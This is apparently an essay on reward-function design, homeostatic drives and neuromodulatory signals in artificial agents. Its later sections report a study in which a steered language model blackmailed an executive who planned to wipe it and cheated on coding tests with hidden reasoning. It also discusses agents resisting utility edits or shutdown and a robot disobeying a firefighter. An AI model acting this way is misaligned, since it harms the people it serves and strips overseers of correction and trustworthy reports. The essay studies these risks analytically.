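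Removing an agent's reward would not cause better goals to emerge. Byrnes points out that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its world and plans with it, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. He sees this as one reason to think that people's concern for justice comes ultimately from inborn drives and not from reasoning alone. The example shows that a planner needs some source of preference, but not that this source must contain anything about justice. A general drive, such as Gershman's preference for good surprises, could produce much behaviour by itself.

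Byrnes worries that a machine with the wrong reward would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and he says nobody knows the right one. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the cortex learns but mostly ignore the signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

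*Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. Its best reason for hope is that people sometimes care about one another. The proof is limited, because the same instincts also produce ruthless people, and because parents, friends and laws restrain nearly everyone. If those restraints are much of the reason most people aren't ruthless, copying the instincts into a machine would not be enough.

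A designer who could write down exactly what a machine should want might not need reward. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* asks why such a designer wouldn't delete the learning code and put the finished motivation straight into the planner. In Byrnes's model, reward is useful because the designer can't do this. The machine develops its concepts as it learns, so the designer can't write code that refers to its concepts of "honesty" or "harm" before they exist, and has to rely on cruder signals, as evolution did with spiders.

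Byrnes believes that language models avoid much of this problem because most of their abilities come from imitating people's writing, and that brain-like machines would lack this protection. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* replied that reinforcement learning plays a growing part in training language models, so the design of their rewards matters too. Another doubted that any single reward could be safe if a very capable machine maximised it hard enough, and suggested that the training environment and separate constraints also matter. That seems likely, and the taxi with a separate limit on risk is a small example. Byrnes's claim can still be right, because even a machine with good constraints needs something to pursue.

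### Inspection, correction and proof

People can check an explicit reward function before anyone trains an agent on it. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* describes eight simple checks and reports that applying them to published research on self-driving cars revealed flaws nearly everywhere. Anyone who reads the function can find some mistakes with simple arithmetic. For example, if a car gets 1 point for each kilometre and loses 100 for a crash, then crashing every 150 kilometres earns more than staying parked. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, had to infer GPT-4o's values from a large number of its choices to find a comparable mistake.

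An explicit utility function is also easier for an engineer to correct. She can change a planner's vase penalty by editing one number, but she has to retrain a network to change its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small language model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Nobody could edit the network to fix only the remaining disagreements.

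But a capable planner might resist the edit. If it gets 2 points per parcel and predicts that the engineer's change will make it deliver fewer parcels, its present utility function gives a higher score to preventing the change than to allowing it. Byrnes thinks this danger comes from preferences about the distant future, not from every kind of motivation, but he expects machines without such preferences to get little done. Networks may have the problem too. In the *Utility Engineering* study, larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed, although the researchers say this doesn't show that the models would actively resist such a change.

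Proof is possible only when the objective is explicit. Abel and colleagues' algorithm can guarantee that a reward makes the right behaviour optimal in a given environment, but not that a network trained on that reward has learned the right behaviour for the right reason. For example, a robot in the two rooms might learn to press the left switch in the first room and the right switch in the second. It would earn full reward if the left switch was always red and the right always blue during training. In a building where the second room's switches were swapped, it would light two red lamps.

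## Artificial agents steered by needs and modulatory signals

The lamp robot earns the same reward for the right lamp whether its battery is full or nearly flat. A mouse, by contrast, finds food less rewarding when it has just eaten, and may ignore food when frightened. Some engineers build agents whose behaviour also depends on their condition. In some of these agents a bodily need changes the reward, and in others a signal changes how the agent chooses or learns.

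### Reward from a simulated body

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal by rewarding it for keeping its internal state in balance. Its walled field contained ten red food balls and ten blue ones, with each color supplying a different nutrient. A neural network controlled the animal using readings from its joints, the distances to nearby food and its two nutrient levels. The animal had to learn both how to walk and what to eat.

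As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, the animal earns reward when its drive falls. The drive here is the squared distance from the setpoints. The animal also loses a little reward for effort and bad posture. Its nutrient levels keep falling, so it can't stand still. If it starts at its setpoints and never eats, it dies after about five and a half minutes of simulated time.

After training, the researchers offered the animals food with a fixed mixture of the two nutrients, as biologists have done with real animals. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of each nutrient, but the only food contains three units of red for every unit of blue. It can't get both amounts right, and biologists have described three ways in which animals compromise:

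| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to both targets | 12 | 4 |
| Make the surplus of one equal the shortage of the other | 15 | 5 |
| Get enough blue and ignore red | 30 | 10 |

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns, which earlier studies had found in locusts, by changing only the simulated metabolism and keeping the reward function the same. In the second version, for example, the body could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a lack of the other. They also kept the first metabolism and weighted blue up to 16 times as heavily as red in the drive, which moved the animals' behaviour from the first pattern towards the third. In the example above, a weighting of 16 to 1 would make the best compromise about 23 units of red and 8 of blue.

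The study compared the animals with the theoretical curves, not with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, so it doesn't show that a homeostatic reward works better. It does suggest that an engineer can predict which need a robot will neglect when it can't meet them all. However, the animals didn't match the curves perfectly. When the test food was mostly red, those with the first metabolism ate too much of it. Yoshida and colleagues think this is because blue balls had cured a shortage of blue during training, so the animals kept collecting them even though the balls now contained mostly red. The averages also include only the animals that survived the test.

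### A need signal for drones

In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents, such as drones, that search a building for a radio beacon. Each agent learns by trial and error how good each move is from each position. It also learns a separate value for each position, which biases its choices when certain cues are nearby. Openings that lead to a clear view of the beacon attract the agent, and areas without GPS repel it.

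Each agent also has a need signal:

need = 0.4 × (share of battery used) + 0.4 × (share of mission time used)

The signal lowers every reward by 0.6 × need and makes the agent's choices less random. When the agent has used half its battery and half its time, its need is 0.4, so the signal lowers the reward for each step by 0.24. Need reaches 0.8 when the battery is empty and no time is left. An agent that picks the better of two moves 73 per cent of the time at the start would then pick it 86 per cent of the time, if the difference between the moves stayed the same.

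The need signal strengthens the pull of the cues and of the learned values in the same proportion. In Doya's terms, it adjusts the randomness of choice, the setting he assigned to noradrenaline, and it also adds a growing penalty for every step. It works more like a deadline than like hunger, which makes food attractive without doing the same for everything else. The simulated building has no charger, and the learned values depend only on position, so an agent can't learn to act differently with a full battery than with an empty one.

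Shan and colleagues compared agents with and without the signal, averaging over 40 simulations. The signal sped up learning in every version of the agent, especially those that could not plan. In the example routes, agents with and without the signal had all learned to fly directly to the beacon after 1,200 practice missions. The signal's main benefit therefore seems to be faster learning, although the researchers show learning curves but don't quantify the difference.

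The cues helped too. The version with both cues and planning learned fastest, stabilizing after about 200 missions, and kept well away from the areas without GPS. Part of this advantage may come from extra information, because the rule for cues uses a map of the openings and the areas without GPS, while an ordinary learner has to find out by trial and error which moves lead there. The same team also found that cues sped up learning in an earlier simulation, described in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026). They suggested that agents could learn which cues matter by recording how much reward usually follows each one.

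The full agent also has to decide how far to trust its planner and how far to trust its habits. It does this much as Sripada thinks brains do, by keeping track of how accurate each has been:

reliability = correct predictions × (all predictions + 1) / wrong predictions

If the planner has been right 90 times in 100 and the habits 50 times, their reliabilities are 909 and 101, so the planner gets 90 per cent of the weight. If the habits improve to 80 in 100, the planner's share falls to 69 per cent. Agents with cues ended up relying less on planning than agents without them. Shan and colleagues think the cues kept the agents out of trouble, which made the results of their habits easier to predict.

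### Signals that change the network itself

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2025 workshop, argues that artificial agents with bodies will need something like neuromodulation to coordinate their behaviour. It points out that a language model learns during a long training period, after which its weights stay fixed, whereas animals learn over many timescales.

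In 2020 Nicolas Vecoven and colleagues built agents in which one small network adjusts the gain of another, meaning how strongly its units respond to a given input. If a unit's gain doubles, an input of 0.5 has the effect that an input of 1 had before. On navigation tasks with hidden features that changed between episodes, these agents learned better than ordinary recurrent networks, which carry information forward in their activity.

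Thomas Miconi and colleagues used a signal to control plasticity in 2019. In their networks, each changeable connection follows a rule like this:

change in connection = signal × activity of the sending unit × activity of the receiving unit

A positive signal strengthens connections between active units, a negative signal weakens them, and a signal of zero leaves them unchanged. The network learns during training when to send the signal. On a task that required discovering which of several cues brought reward, networks with the signal succeeded, while ordinary networks and networks whose connections changed without a signal mostly failed.

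In both cases the engineer supplies the reward and the signal helps the network learn how to get it, so neither signal gives the agent a goal.

Yann LeCun's design comes closer to combining modulation with built-in goals. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent that plans its actions to keep a cost low:

cost = intrinsic cost + critic's forecast of later intrinsic cost

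The intrinsic cost measures things like pain and hunger, and learning can't change it. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. If a robot's low battery gives an intrinsic cost of 1 now and the critic predicts a further 4 before the robot can recharge, the total is 5, so the robot has a reason to head for the charger early. The critic has much the same role as Byrnes's thought assessors.

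LeCun also includes a configurator, which sets the agent up for its current task and can change how much each part of the cost counts. It is the part of the design most like a neuromodulator, and it could weaken the protection that a fixed cost is meant to provide. If the intrinsic cost includes a penalty for injuring people, a configurator able to set that penalty's weight to zero could disable it. LeCun's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments, so it doesn't compare the design with a baseline.

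### Emotion concepts in language models

Nobody built needs or neuromodulators into today's language models, but the models learn from text about people. Having some representation of anger makes it easier to predict what an angry person will do next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

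The researchers asked the model to write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector. They could measure how strongly the pattern was present as the model read or wrote, or "steer" the model by adding the pattern to its activity. The strength of these patterns depends on more than emotional words. For example, when a user mentions taking a painkiller, it changes with the dose even if the rest of the sentence stays the same.

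Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's internal activity would change its preferences, a question that Mazeika and colleagues had left open. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points would raise the model's chance of choosing an activity over an equally rated one from 50 to 77 per cent.

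Steering also changed what the model did in more serious situations. In one test, it played an email assistant that learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 72 per cent of trials with some of the "desperate" vector added, and in none with the same amount of the "calm" vector added. In another test, the model was asked to write a program that could add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. Without steering, it cheated 30 per cent of the time by writing code that worked on the test lists but could fail on others. It always cheated with "desperate" added and never with the same amount subtracted.

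An emotion vector affects several behaviours together, much as a neuromodulator does, so an engineer who uses one to fix a problem may cause another. Adding "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating, but it also made the model more likely to go along with users' false beliefs. The effects also don't lie on a single scale from bad to good. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. A little anger made it more common, but a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to use as blackmail.

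The effects differ greatly in how long they last. A worm can keep dwelling for many minutes because its circuit sustains the state. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including the emotions of users and fictional characters. The model can use earlier text to work out how a character felt, but this is closer to retrieving information than to staying in a mood.

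*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also reports that steering can shift the emotion in a model's writing in several languages. But a change in behaviour doesn't show that the model has the emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model uses its concepts to predict text, so changing its concept of fear should change what it writes, even if it has no fear of its own. Stronger evidence would be internal activity that depends on the system's own history and can't be explained by what people have written about emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise don't claim that the model feels anything.

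### Whether goals that can be met are safer

A common worry about artificial agents is that they will never stop seeking more resources. A robot that gets 2 points for every parcel can always earn more by getting another van, more electricity or more time before someone switches it off. A robot with a goal it can satisfy, such as keeping ten parcels on a shelf, has no reason to collect an eleventh. Having several such goals may also discourage a robot from sacrificing one completely for another. If the drive it tries to reduce is the sum of squared shortages, letting one need go 4 units short adds 16, while correcting a shortage of 1 elsewhere removes only 1.

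The Estonian researcher Roland Pihlakas has argued for goals like these, and in 2025 he and his colleagues tested language models on simple tasks based on them. A model might have to keep a quantity near a target for many steps, or manage two quantities at once. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they later began to consume more and more, or pursued one goal and neglected the other, and they rarely recovered. Their mistakes looked like those of an agent trying to maximise one thing rather than one that had become incoherent.

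The result shows that telling a model to stop at a target doesn't guarantee that it will. It is weaker evidence about agents trained with a homeostatic reward, because the models in the study only read about their targets. The models may also have failed to stop because they tend to continue any pattern they have started, such as increasing consumption three times in a row. Newer models may do better than the ones Pihlakas and colleagues tested.

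Even an agent that understands its target perfectly can pursue it without limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips might never stop, because it could never be completely certain that it had made enough. Similarly, an agent that has already met a need can go to any length to keep it met.

Suppose the robot's shelf is full, so its drive is 0, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a thief will empty the shelf. An empty shelf means a drive of 10² = 100, so the expected drive is 1. A lock cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent and the expected drive to 0.1. Adding a camera cuts it to 0.01. Each further safeguard would lower it a little more, so the robot always has something to do.

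A small penalty for effort would stop the robot from adding safeguards indefinitely. If the penalty is 0.05 per safeguard, the lock and the camera are worth adding because they save 0.9 and 0.09. The next safeguard would save only 0.009, so the robot stops. The same penalty wouldn't stop the robot that gets 2 points for every parcel, because each new parcel is worth as much as the last. This is an advantage of goals that can be met, though a more capable robot might need so little effort for each safeguard that it kept adding them for much longer.

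This advantage doesn't extend to shutdown. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off, and the shelf would then empty, the expected drive is 10. Preventing this would lower the expected drive far more than the lock would. Goals that can be met therefore give an agent less reason to acquire things without limit, but may still give it a strong reason to resist being stopped.

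### Needs that conflict with instructions

The risk is greater if the robot has needs of its own. For example, a rescue robot with a strong enough drive to keep its battery charged will leave a burning building even if a firefighter tells it to stay until the battery runs out. Byrnes raised a similar objection to LeCun's design in 2023, arguing that built-in drives could set a machine against the people using it and that nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would prevent this.

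Some researchers hope better drives are the answer. In the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, suggests that studying animal drives and emotions could help people "build dogs, not wolves". Dogs are a hopeful example because they have needs of their own and usually get on well with people. But breeders had thousands of years to select friendly dogs, and a dog that turns out badly can do only limited damage.

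An engineer can avoid some of the conflict by giving the robot needs that concern its work rather than its survival. Keeping a room at 20 degrees, for example, is a goal that can be met. The safety argument for satiable goals doesn't require a machine to look after itself, although people often discuss the two ideas together.

Signals that change an agent's state may also make the agent harder to inspect when that state is learned by a network. Shan and colleagues' need signal avoids this problem because anyone can calculate it from the battery level and the time. But when Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude more "desperate" in the coding test, it cheated more, and its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone reading only the text would have missed the cause.

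In one unsteered run, the activity of the "desperate" vector rose as the model's programs failed and fell when its cheating worked. An engineer who knows which vector to measure could use a rise like this as a warning. She would still have to test the model in different states, because the same model never, sometimes or always cheated on the same task, depending on the steering. Passing a safety test when calm may not predict how an agent behaves under pressure.

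### Machines with something at stake

When one of Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals dies, the computer starts another episode. By contrast, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio, the neurologist who developed the somatic marker hypothesis, proposed machines whose survival would really be at risk. They suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that damage would matter to the robot and the robot could detect it. The robot would have to keep its body in working order, guided by something equivalent to feelings.

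Man and Damasio expect this to make robots more intelligent. A robot that can be hurt has a reason to care whether a surface is sharp or a room too hot, and can judge an unfamiliar situation by what it might do to its body. This is again a proposal, and they had no such robot to compare with an ordinary one.

If someone built the robot, we would have to ask whether it matters morally what happens to it. The argument that it does might go like this:

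1. Something has interests if events can be good or bad for it, apart from their effects on anyone else.
2. A machine that has to maintain itself can do well or badly by its own standard, which is whether it stays in working order.
3. So such a machine could have interests, and people might owe it some consideration.

The robot would detect its own damage, act to limit it and give up other things to do so. At least in its behaviour, this makes it more like an animal than a car, which needs oil but whose breakdown matters only to its owner.

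The usual reply is that a system can regulate something without feeling it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and nobody thinks it suffers when the room gets cold. The human body is a better example, because it regulates blood pressure all day without our feeling anything. If regulation can happen without feeling even in people, we can't infer that a machine feels just because it regulates itself. And if interests require feeling, the second step of the argument doesn't show that the machine has any.

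A defender of the proposal could say that feelings matter when needs conflict. The body can adjust blood pressure automatically, but someone who is both hungry and in pain has to decide what to do, and feelings may be how the brain compares the two. This is a reasonable idea, but Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals also choose between competing needs, and few people would say that they feel hungry. The defender would have to explain why choosing between needs involves feelings only when the body is real.

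Some researchers think the body makes the difference. In the workshop report, Alexander Ororbia argues for "mortal computation", in which a machine's information processing depends on the particular physical system that carries it out, as an animal's does. Such a machine couldn't restart on another computer, so it would have more to lose than a simulation has, but this wouldn't show that it felt anything about the loss.

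Existing artificial systems each have only part of what Man and Damasio want. Claude has representations of fear and desperation that affect its behavior, but it has no body to regulate. Yoshida and colleagues' artificial animals have needs but no concept of fear. Their nutrient levels meet part of the test in *Functional Emotion Without Character* because they record the animal's own history and do not come from human writing. A phone's charge indicator does the same, so that test can't be enough to identify feeling.

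Until someone finds a better test, engineers can reduce both the moral risk and the safety risk by giving robots needs that concern their work rather than their own survival. A robot that has to keep a shelf full may still protect itself by avoiding damage and recharging its battery, but only because it has to keep working to fill the shelf.
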